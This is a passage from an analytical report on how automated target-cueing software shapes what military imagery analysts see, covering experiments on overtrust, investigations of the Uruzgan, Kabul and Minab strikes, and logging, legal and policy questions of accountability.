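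A correct cue saves more time in larger scenes. If the formula held for 8,000 vehicles, an unaided search would take about 19 minutes, while a correctly cued one would still take about five seconds. Many of the vehicles would have moved before an unaided analyst checked them.

False cues can cancel this benefit. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an experiment by Jauer and colleagues in which people searched radar images for targets with and without automatic cues.

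| Cues | Targets found |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Three false alarms per image | 67% |
| One false alarm per image | 90% |
| No false alarms | 93% |

See and colleagues then ran their own test for the US Air Force, in which 12 observers looked for a missile launcher in radar images. They viewed 180 images with four cue boxes each and the same 180 without boxes. Overall, the boxes made them more confident but not faster or more accurate. This is consistent with Jauer's results, because with one launcher and four boxes, at least three boxes in every image marked something else. When all four boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than they did without boxes. They did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles.

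Every image contained a launcher, so the observers never had to decide that a scene was empty, which analysts watching a city have to do constantly.

There is less evidence that cueing reduces fatigue. It probably spares analysts some tedious searching, but waiting for rare alerts can be tedious too.

### When a person and software do better together

Suppose an analyst judges objects correctly 84 percent of the time and the software 60 percent, the rates from the Army tests of Maven, and that their errors are unrelated. For a simple yes-or-no question, they disagree in two ways:

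analyst right, software wrong: 0.84 × 0.40 ≈ 0.34

software right, analyst wrong: 0.16 × 0.60 ≈ 0.10

The analyst is right in about 78 percent of the disagreements. Without other information, the best policy is to always follow the analyst, which gives 84 percent accuracy, the same as the analyst alone. If the software were 95 percent accurate, the analyst would be right in only about 22 percent of the disagreements, and the best policy would be to follow the software.

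To be more accurate together than either is alone, the analyst and the software need some way to tell when the analyst is likely to be right in a disagreement. The analyst might be reliable on trucks but not on people, or might get new information from a close-up camera. Without a way to tell, overruling good software can easily add errors. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* predicted that people matching faces with the help of a 95 percent accurate algorithm would do better than they would unaided, but still worse than the algorithm alone.

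It is easier to gain from teamwork when the task is to find objects. If the software finds 70 of 100 vehicles and an analyst searching independently finds 60, together they find

100 − (30 × 0.40) = 88

This works only if the analyst searches the original imagery and not just the software's detections.

### What the usual remedies achieve

A display can show how confident the software is, or how thoroughly engineers have tested it. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, some suggestions came from an adviser with "extensive testing and training" and others from one still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' attention to the label is encouraging, but it didn't help them because the label had no connection to whether a suggestion was right. Confidence labels are useful only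 if they are accurate, and detectors often produce inaccurate confidence scores.

Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The same research supports using displays that encourage people to check the software's output for themselves.

Checking a cue takes time. Warden and colleagues compared three cues for people searching a room of 48 objects: an arrow pointing to the target, a small map showing its location and a picture of it. In their earlier experiment, where the cues were always correct, the arrow saved five seconds, the map four and the picture one. In the new experiment, some of the 56 participants received cues that were wrong in 17 percent of trials. The most effective cue was also the one people most often followed without checking. A picture saves less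 time but gives people something to compare with the object in front of them.

Extra confirmation clicks probably do little on their own. In each trial, Holbrook and colleagues' participants identified the target, identified it again after the robot spoke, and then chose whether to fire. Most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. The researchers suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment about planning healthy meals, but that is a very different task from targeting. Recording an analyst's first answer would at least let a supervisor see how often the analyst changed it after seeing the software's.

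The evidence for training is more promising but indirect. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped serving analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, which is a different skill from checking detections. The West Point cadets receive training in AI and in military decision-making, which may explain why they followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. The difference in following wrong advice persisted after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the cadets may differ from civilians in other ways, such as motivation. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI if it makes people resemble those in the middle of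 the curve.

Of these remedies, only random samples of unflagged imagery, such as the randomly moving live window described earlier, directly address what the software leaves out. They are useful for estimating the software's recall but are unlikely to catch rare targets. If people marked 400 moving vehicles in such a sample and the software had reported 89 percent of them, the recall estimate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But if one target remains among 9,891 unflagged people and vehicles, checking a random 1 percent of them has only a 1 percent chance of including it.

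The people checking the samples would also be looking for rare things, and would miss some of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce such misses, including making people search more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

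More recent experiments have had some success with motivation and with false feedback, though a commander could hardly justify misleading analysts about their accuracy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines another approach, adding test images that contain known targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such images did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Test images could still be useful for aerial imagery because they show how many known targets an analyst misses. Vehicles that the software missed on earlier flights would make good test cases.

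### How far the results apply to military staff

The effects on attention probably apply to trained staff. Everyone in the simulated drone experiment was military, and the cues still drew their attention away from unexpected targets. In Yeh and colleagues' test, military participants found mines no faster or more accurately than civilians, but each group had only eight people, so only a large difference would have been detectable. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

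The rates at which people defer to advice are much less transferable to analysts. They ranged from 8 percent for cadets who could check the answer to 67 percent for online participants who had to rely on a blurry memory. Experienced analysts have more experience to draw on than either group and may have colleagues to ask, but they may also be more tired and have less time. Success also varies with individual attitudes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people used AI suggestions to extract emissions figures from company reports, and their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did.

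Asking staff whether they trust the software is not enough to predict how they will behave. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. Holbrook and colleagues measured behavior instead, and most of their participants gave in to a robot whose advice was random.

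No published experiment appears to have studied serving analysts working with wide-area imagery while software hides part of the scene. Kahn and colleagues could not measure how often people miss what software hides, because their respondents always saw the aircraft and answered before any advice appeared. An armed force could test this with recorded flights by giving one group of analysts the full imagery and another only what the software selected.

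Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's procedures can also require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who follows such a procedure may make the same mistake as one who personally trusts the software too much, but whoever wrote the procedure is responsible.

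## What strike investigations could reconstruct

Researchers running an experiment know the right answer, so they can measure how often people follow a wrong cue. After a real strike, investigators have to use the surviving records to work out what each person saw and was told. They did this in detail for two US strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan, where people made the errors using ordinary drone video. The third case is a 2026 strike on a school in Iran. Press reports put part of the blame on AI, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

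### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles near a US special operations team in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. A Predator drone then followed two SUVs and a pickup truck for hours. Its pilot and camera operator sat in Nevada, while analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat window. The team on the ground had no video and relied on the radio, so its commander usually heard the screeners' observations only after the drone crew rephrased them.

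The Defense Department released the Uruzgan investigation file in 28 parts in May 2011 (ACLU, *Uruzgan Investigation*, 2011). The crew's transcript lets readers follow one observation over about two hours.

| Who was speaking | What they said about children |
|---|---|
| Screener, in the chat | "At least one child" near an SUV |
| Camera operator, to the pilot | Doubted that children would be out at that hour; maybe a teenager |
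| Pilot, to the ground team | "Two possible children" |
| Drone crew, when the team asked about ages | Adolescents, in their early teens |
| Ground team's radio operator | A 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous |

The pilot complained that the screeners did not say "possible" child, then added the word when passing on their report, so the ground team heard the crew's doubt as if it were the screeners'. The pilot also asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but not rifles. Some of the rewording may have reflected honest uncertainty about a poor picture, and a screener also later changed the description to teenagers. Village elders said afterwards that the dead included boys aged three and four.

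The crew made other mistakes that made the travellers seem hostile. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign they were Taliban. The pilot reported 21 men of fighting age, no women and two possible children. The vehicles carried 30 civilians, including women, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Stars and Stripes reported that the special operations troops believed a Taliban force was trying to outflank them. Even a route leading away from the troops could therefore look like an attack.

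There was also pressure to decide early. According to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction in Geographical Imaginations, the gunship's commander warned at 5:31 that fuel was running out and that the aircraft could stay at most five more minutes unless it had a target to fire on. The gunship left without firing, and helicopters attacked the vehicles about three hours later.

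Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army investigation, concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. The investigation also criticised commanders on the ground, and the NATO commander, General Stanley McChrystal, punished six officers.

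The death toll is unclear even in this unusually full record. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. That total of 35 is five more than the number of people reported in the vehicles. The Army made 23 compensation payments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. Several people watching the video at first thought the vehicles had hit a Taliban bomb.

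Automated detection had no reported role in Uruzgan. People found the vehicles, described them and decided what the descriptions meant. Software that drew a box around each person might have corrected the count, but it would still have had to determine whether a small figure was a child, and the crew could have disputed its labels as they disputed the screeners' assessments.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

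During the American evacuation of Kabul, a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack on the airport. It followed the car of Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for eight hours before a drone fired a missile at it in the courtyard of his home. The strike killed ten civilians. Seven were children, three of them aged three or younger, according to the names and ages published by CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war.

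The cell's first error was following the wrong car. It had intelligence warning of a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Kabul. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, told reporters that the cell never found that Corolla and followed Ahmadi's instead. The cell then saw his ordinary errands as suspicious. It thought the containers in his car held explosives, but a security camera at his workplace had recorded him filling containers with water.

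A long period of observation can make a wrong conclusion feel much better supported than it is. Suppose a bomber is twice as likely as an aid worker to do each of five things, such as loading heavy containers or stopping at a certain house. If the five observations are independent, together they multiply the odds that the driver is a bomber by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

But if people interpret the last four as suspicious only because of the first, those four add nothing and the odds only double. Eight hours of video may then contain little more evidence than the first hour.

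Said's team reviewed the data the strike cell had and the cell's communications, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The team also interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Said found no violation of the law and blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

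The recording also contained evidence of a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, which the people making the decision had missed. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said says the reviewers had "the luxury of time" to study the data over weeks, while the cell had hours. That is a fair defence of the individuals. The full video mattered because it let the reviewers look for things that nobody had mentioned at the time.

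Outsiders can check much less of this. The Air Force classified the full report, and The Intercept (2021) described the public version as a one-page summary. In January 2022, after a lawsuit by the New York Times, the Pentagon released about 25 minutes of silent footage from two drones. Compared with eight hours of surveillance, that is at most

25 ÷ 480 ≈ 5 percent

The released footage shows the minutes around the strike, with blurred figures moving in and near the courtyard. It doesn't show the hours in which the cell became convinced that Ahmadi was an attacker. A year after the footage came out, the same newspaper obtained 66 partly redacted pages from an earlier Central Command inquiry through a lawsuit.

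Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from the strike, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* found the review remarkably narrow and argued that the case raised questions about the drone programme's basic methods. The Uruzgan strike supports the article's argument, because in both cases people settled early on an explanation for a vehicle's movements and then fitted new observations to it.

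Said did not mention automated detection in his public findings. It may be covered in the classified report, but people can mistake one white car for another, and water for explosives, without faulty software.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor listed 156 dead, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of those names. Earlier reports in Iranian state media had put the toll at 175 or more.

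The school building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The article also cites a CNN report that officials had been warned to recheck old intelligence before the strikes, in which one source said, "It was obviously old info."

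An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The digital tool the analyst used had no link to the military's official target database. People reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late.

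According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had been up for around three years, so the imagery's age alone can't explain the mistake. Someone may have kept an even older label without checking it against the image, or may have seen the fence and not understood what it meant.

It is unclear what the planners thought they were attacking. One source told the Washington Post that the US had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or planners had mistaken the school for the depot, according to the text carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other accounts describe the intended target as a naval base. These could all describe parts of one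 compound, but an investigator would need the database entry to know.

Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in war. Former officials said much the same in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The article notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos.

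A Bloomberg investigation in September gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI as a factor alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

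Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the statements made in March, because its sources knew the results of the review. But they are anonymous, and "recommended" could describe very different events:

- A vision model examined a satellite image and wrongly classified the school as a military building.
- Software took the site from the old database and ranked it highly, without examining any image.
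- A language model summarised the database entry and left out its age.
- Planners had already chosen the site, and the software only displayed it and suggested a weapon.

Only the first would be an error of automated detection. The second seems to fit the reported facts best, since the database was wrong before any software read it. The software could still have failed if a recommendation based on a ten-year-old entry looked as reliable as one based on that morning's image. Palantir's denial and Bloomberg's report could then both be partly right, if the software worked as designed but people assumed it had checked something it had not.

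The role of automated detection at Minab is therefore unknown. No published account mentions wide-area motion imagery, and motion detection would be of little use against a building. Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran. The Minab strike therefore probably passed through Maven, but this doesn't show what the system did. Maven includes Anthropic's model Claude, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

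The Pentagon has published very little. Its investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In May, Central Command's Admiral Cooper acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

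A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Outsiders used satellite photos, videos and witnesses to establish what hit the school and who died, but that evidence can't show what was on a planner's screen.

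### The records a review of software would need

The public record has become thinner with each case, though more may emerge about Minab.

| | Uruzgan | Kabul | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people said to each other | Redacted transcript | Mostly classified | Unpublished |
| Imagery they used | Described in the transcript | About 25 minutes of video | Unpublished |
| Official findings | Redacted file in 28 parts | Short summary, plus part of an earlier inquiry | Unpublished |
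| Role of automated detection | None reported | None reported | Unknown |

Investigators could explain the Uruzgan strike from video, chat logs and transcripts because people had put every important decision into words. When a detector leaves out a person, there is no conversation about it, so to review the omission investigators need records that neither Afghan case required.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
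|---|---|
| Software version and settings | How to repeat exactly what ran that day |
| Thresholds, including the display's | Whether a weak detection could have reached the screen |
| Dropped detections, with scores and reasons | What the software found but did not pass on |
| Raw imagery | What the software never detected |
| Recording of the analyst's screen | What a person could actually have seen |

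Suppose a wide-area sensor watches a house before a strike. The software detects a person in the courtyard with a score of 0.55, but reports only detections that score at least 0.60. The aircraft sends down imagery of the street but not the courtyard. If investigators have only a record of what the analyst's screen showed, they will find no sign of the person. If they have only the raw imagery, they will see the person and may blame the analyst for missing someone who never appeared on the screen.

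Even a careful rerun of the detection software can mislead investigators if they don't have the version used at the time of the strike. Suppose that version scored a person too low to trigger an alert, but developers have since improved the detector and it now gives the same person 0.65, which is high enough. The investigators would wrongly conclude that the analyst had received an alert and ignored it. Such updates can come within days, as they did in Maven's first field trial.

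Because the common data format gives only a count of dropped detections, investigators would need a full log, which would take up little space. At 100 bytes each, 8,000 detections a second for eight hours, the length of the Kabul surveillance, come to

100 × 8,000 × 28,800 ≈ 23 billion bytes

or 23 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The raw imagery from ARGUS-IS would fill about 62 terabytes over the same period even after tenfold compression, some 2,700 times as much. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete the log. Investigators would still need the imagery to find anyone the software missed.

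Somebody also has to save the imagery before the system overwrites it. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for 19 days before admitting the mistake. By then, a wide-area recording kept for only six hours would have been overwritten, and one kept for 30 days would have had 11 days left. Waiting for a credible report of civilian deaths before saving the imagery is therefore risky, especially when the people watching initially believe, as some did in Uruzgan, that the enemy caused the explosion. Preserving the imagery and logs automatically after every strike would be safer.

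For a target that comes from a database, as the one in Minab apparently did, investigators would need different records: the entry as it stood that day, the date of the image behind it, each later review, and a log of whether anyone opened a newer image before approving the strike. The 2019 note shows that keeping a record is not enough if the people choosing targets can't find it. A good record also doesn't guarantee an outside check. Hudson points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians.

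## Who answers for a strike when software chose what was seen

In the courtyard example, the software gave a person a score just below its threshold, and the commander who ordered the strike never learned that anyone was there. The analyst, the engineer who set the threshold and the officials who bought the software all contributed, and each might truthfully say that they followed the rules and did not know about the person. Deciding who should answer for the death first requires finding out why the software left the person out.

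### Why the selection may be impossible to inspect

Ling (2024), a former technical sergeant in the US Air Force's drone surveillance programme, argues in *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare* that corporate secrecy, patents, complexity and state secrets make the logic of AI targeting systems inaccessible. Patents are a questionable inclusion, because inventors normally have to publish an invention to patent it. Failure to keep data is a more serious obstacle to understanding these systems.

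A neural network has so many internal values that even its developers may be unable to give a short, true reason for a score of 0.55. Publishing those values would not help much, but testing would, because engineers can measure how often the network misses people in shade without knowing why. A whole chain of software is even harder to explain. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the white paper with the camp scenario, calls it "highly challenging" to make several layers transparent in combination.

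But much of a filter is simple. Subtracting a median background and sending only the top 50 detections each take a few lines of code. Anyone with the settings and a log could follow these steps, so better explanations of neural networks would solve only part of the problem.

A company may refuse to reveal its training images, code or test results because competitors could copy them. Confidential disclosure would address that concern. A government can write into the contract that its investigators may inspect everything, and it has far more bargaining power before it signs than after a strike.

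Classification keeps outsiders from learning what the government itself may already know. After the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, officials repeatedly declined to discuss how the review process applied to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who learned that a detector misses people in shade would stay in the shade. That justifies withholding the error rates from the public, but not from an inspector with a security clearance.

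If nobody kept the data, a court order cannot recover it. Investigators might rerun the software on similar footage and find that it misses 10 percent of people in courtyards, but they still would not know whether it missed a particular person before the strike.

| Obstacle | Disclosure | Testing | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is hard to explain | Helps little | Shows how often it fails | Shows what it did that day |
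| Trade secrets | Cures it | Helps if the contract allows it | Helps if the buyer controls the log |
| Classification | Cures it for those allowed to read | Helps only if they see the results | Helps only if they see the log |
| Data never kept | No help | Gives an average, not this case | Cures it, but only for later strikes |

### What the law requires people to check

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take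 feasible precautions.

"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them then, not on what investigators discover later.

How much an empty screen helps with verification depends on how many people the system misses. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a civilian is in a courtyard like this one. In the earlier illustration of how losses multiply, only about 45 percent of relevant objects reached an analyst, so the system would miss the civilian 55 percent of the time. If the screen shows nobody, the chance that a civilian is there is still

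0.30 × 0.55 ÷ (0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70) ≈ 0.19

The risk has fallen only from 30 to 19 percent. It would have fallen to 2 percent if the system had shown analysts 95 percent of the people present.

A commander who doesn't know the software's miss rate can't judge whether the lack of an alert means the courtyard was empty or the software missed someone. If the crew could have turned a close-up camera to the courtyard in ten seconds, looking was probably feasible, and the lack of an alert is a weak excuse for not looking. If the aircraft had no camera to spare, looking may not have been feasible, but the commander still had to judge whether the evidence was good enough to attack.

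Judging people by what they knew gives an armed force an incentive not to measure what its filter misses, because its commanders then remain genuinely unaware of the misses. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations. This broader duty arguably covers choosing and testing the filter, though how far it reaches is unsettled.

The Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual in July 2023 to say that planners must presume people and buildings to be civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The presumption helps someone whom the analyst can see but not identify, but it does little for someone who never appears on the screen, because nobody knows that person is there.

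Under *command responsibility*, superiors are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is poorly suited to a filter's errors. Software can't commit a crime, and a person who makes an honest mistake by relying on it usually hasn't committed one either, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge.

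Under *state responsibility*, a state answers for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty, and Article 91 of the protocol can oblige it to pay compensation for violations. This suits cases in which many people each contributed a little. But victims still have to show that the attack broke the law, and often only the state holds the records they need. Few courts can hear their claims.

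### Whether a filter is part of a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. If a surveillance filter counts as part of a weapon, lawyers should review it before anyone uses it to plan attacks.

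Ling quotes an official US definition in which a weapon system includes the weapons and "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel". Read broadly, this definition includes the software that finds the targets. The Air Force also calls its Distributed Common Ground System, the network that analyses drone imagery, the "SENTINEL weapon system". The name alone is weak evidence, because the Air Force uses "weapon system" for other equipment that doesn't fire anything, but it makes it harder to argue that analysing imagery is obviously unrelated to weapons.

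The strongest argument against including filters in legal reviews is that the category would have no clear limit. Weather forecasts, maps and radios also affect where bombs fall, and few people would want a legal review of each new weather model. Detection software also changes often, and lawyers can't review every version from scratch if developers update it six times in eight days, as they did in Maven's first trial.

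Reviewing each use of the software would be more workable. A detector that counts traffic needs no weapons review. But once staff treat its lack of alerts as evidence that a courtyard is empty, it does part of the verification that Article 57 requires, and "method of warfare" can reasonably cover that practice. Lawyers could approve the practice on a condition, such as a minimum recall for people, and engineers could then update the software as long as each version met that condition.

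### What US policy covers

The central US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the 2023 version as the first major update since 2012. The directive requires weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, clear displays, and technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

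The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system, so it appears not to cover a filter on a tethered balloon or in a ground station. A filter on an armed Reaper is harder to classify, because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems includes those that identify possible targets and cue them to an operator. If the filter counts, the testing and audit requirements apply, but semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the review by senior officials.

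The distinction between armed and unarmed aircraft is odd, because an unarmed aircraft can pass a position to an armed one within seconds. A person whom the unarmed aircraft's software missed is in just as much danger.

The directive has other gaps. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it doesn't define an "appropriate" level of human judgment or specify who decides. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

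The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including through auditable methods, data sources and design documents. The principle mostly concerns how a system was built. A programme could keep excellent design documents and still delete every detection the software dropped at the end of a flight. The camp white paper defines traceability more broadly, to include monitoring, auditing, logging and who is responsible for a wrong decision.

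One promising provision of the directive makes the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for setting standards for collecting data after a system enters service. Those standards could require a log of dropped detections, at least for systems the directive covers.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the January 2023 text is the latest version that is clearly public.

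The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations it lists there concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the rights of Americans. None concerns a foreign civilian whom a filter missed. Other parts could help investigators. The memorandum requires contracts or other measures to prevent companies from materially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should make it easier to establish which version ran on a given day. It also gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI.

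The memorandum replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance, which had set minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses of AI. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that this removed guardrails. The administration argues that the earlier rules slowed the adoption of tools that can protect troops and make operations more precise.

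A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets. Gallego (2026) also asked which civilian-harm staff cover AI decision support, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group has any such staff of its own. In December 2023, a Pentagon instruction set up procedures for preventing, assessing and responding to civilian harm, but the press reported in March 2025 that the department planned to close the offices supporting that work. It is unclear how much of the system still operates. Officials familiar with the Minab review later listed staff cuts among the causes of that strike.

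Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should extend from drones and munitions to the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the force. But its proposed wording covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a filter that shows targets to a person. Elsewhere, CSIS describes the expanded scope as any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the filter, and perhaps even weather forecasting software. The choice between these two versions would determine whether most of the software in a wide-area system needs testing under the directive.

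### How far the filter makes the decision

The geographer Louise Amoore argues in *Cloud Ethics* (2020) that an algorithm reduces many possible readings of a scene to a single output, such as a score. Because the person "in the loop" starts from that output, she argues, that person is not an independent check from outside the system. Amoore also doubts that disclosing the code would settle who is responsible, because an algorithm's behaviour depends partly on its data and the people who use it.

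In *Neocolonial Visions*, Downey uses ARGUS-IS and Project Maven to make a related argument about aerial surveillance. Armed forces have to collect data on the ordinary lives of whole communities to recognise unusual behaviour. People then label the training images using their existing ideas about threats, and the software amplifies any bias in the labels. Downey concludes that life-and-death judgments pass to an "unaccountable algorithmic gaze", which continues a colonial tradition of mapping people to control them.

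Downey relies partly on the maker's claims, including that ARGUS-IS could supply thumbnails and data for about 40,000 targets, and tends to describe the system as all-seeing. Detectors whose performance has been measured fall well short of that. This weakens the claim of total surveillance but arguably strengthens the point about accountability, because people may trust a view of a city that has large gaps.

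A detection label can also include a judgment about hostility. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, cites a report that Maven's 38 object classes included "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can show a pickup, but determining whether it belongs to ISIS requires other evidence. An analyst who sees the label on the screen may assume that the imagery itself showed the link to ISIS.

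Suchman mainly argues that the word "precision" hides this problem. A missile can land within a metre of its aim point and still kill the wrong person, because accurate guidance doesn't show that the target was legitimate.

Robert Work, who founded Maven, gave the best reply in 2021. He argued that misidentified targets are the biggest cause of unintended attacks, that people make such mistakes all the time, and that there is a moral duty to find out whether AI can reduce them. Suchman objects that this uses human failure to justify more automation, with software that learns from the same human categories. Both could be right, because software might spot a child whom a tired analyst missed and also repeat a bad label on every flight. Work called the claim that AI could reduce mistakes a hypothesis, and there is still too little public evidence to test it because nobody has published error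 rates for whole systems in use.

Commanders have always acted on information that somebody else selected. In Uruzgan, the drone crew reworded the screeners' reports before they reached the ground commander. A human scout can explain afterwards where they looked and what they ignored, but investigators can learn this about software only from a log. With a good log, engineers can also rerun the software exactly, which nobody can do with a scout's search. If several units use the same detector, all of them may miss the same kind of person.

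### When many people each do a little

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term *problem of many hands* for the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a decision when so many people contribute to it. Ling argues that today's network of sensors, databases, companies and weapons has this problem on a huge scale. The network's size and unclear legal category both hamper oversight.

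*Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) gives an example from research on intelligence agencies' internal social media. One analyst tags someone as a security risk, and others add the same tag. The system can then show that, say, five analysts have confirmed the risk, although four of them may have relied on the first. The count looks like independent evidence, and the reason for the original tag is hard to find.

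Fitzgerald also describes Operation Igloo White, in which US aircraft scattered electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War and bombers attacked where the signals came from. The crews could count a strike as accurate if it hit the location of the signal, whoever was there. This distanced them from responsibility for the people they killed. The system had no neural networks, so the problem can arise without complex software.

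Organisations can reduce it by naming the person who owns each choice before the system flies.

| Choice | Possible owner | What the owner should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
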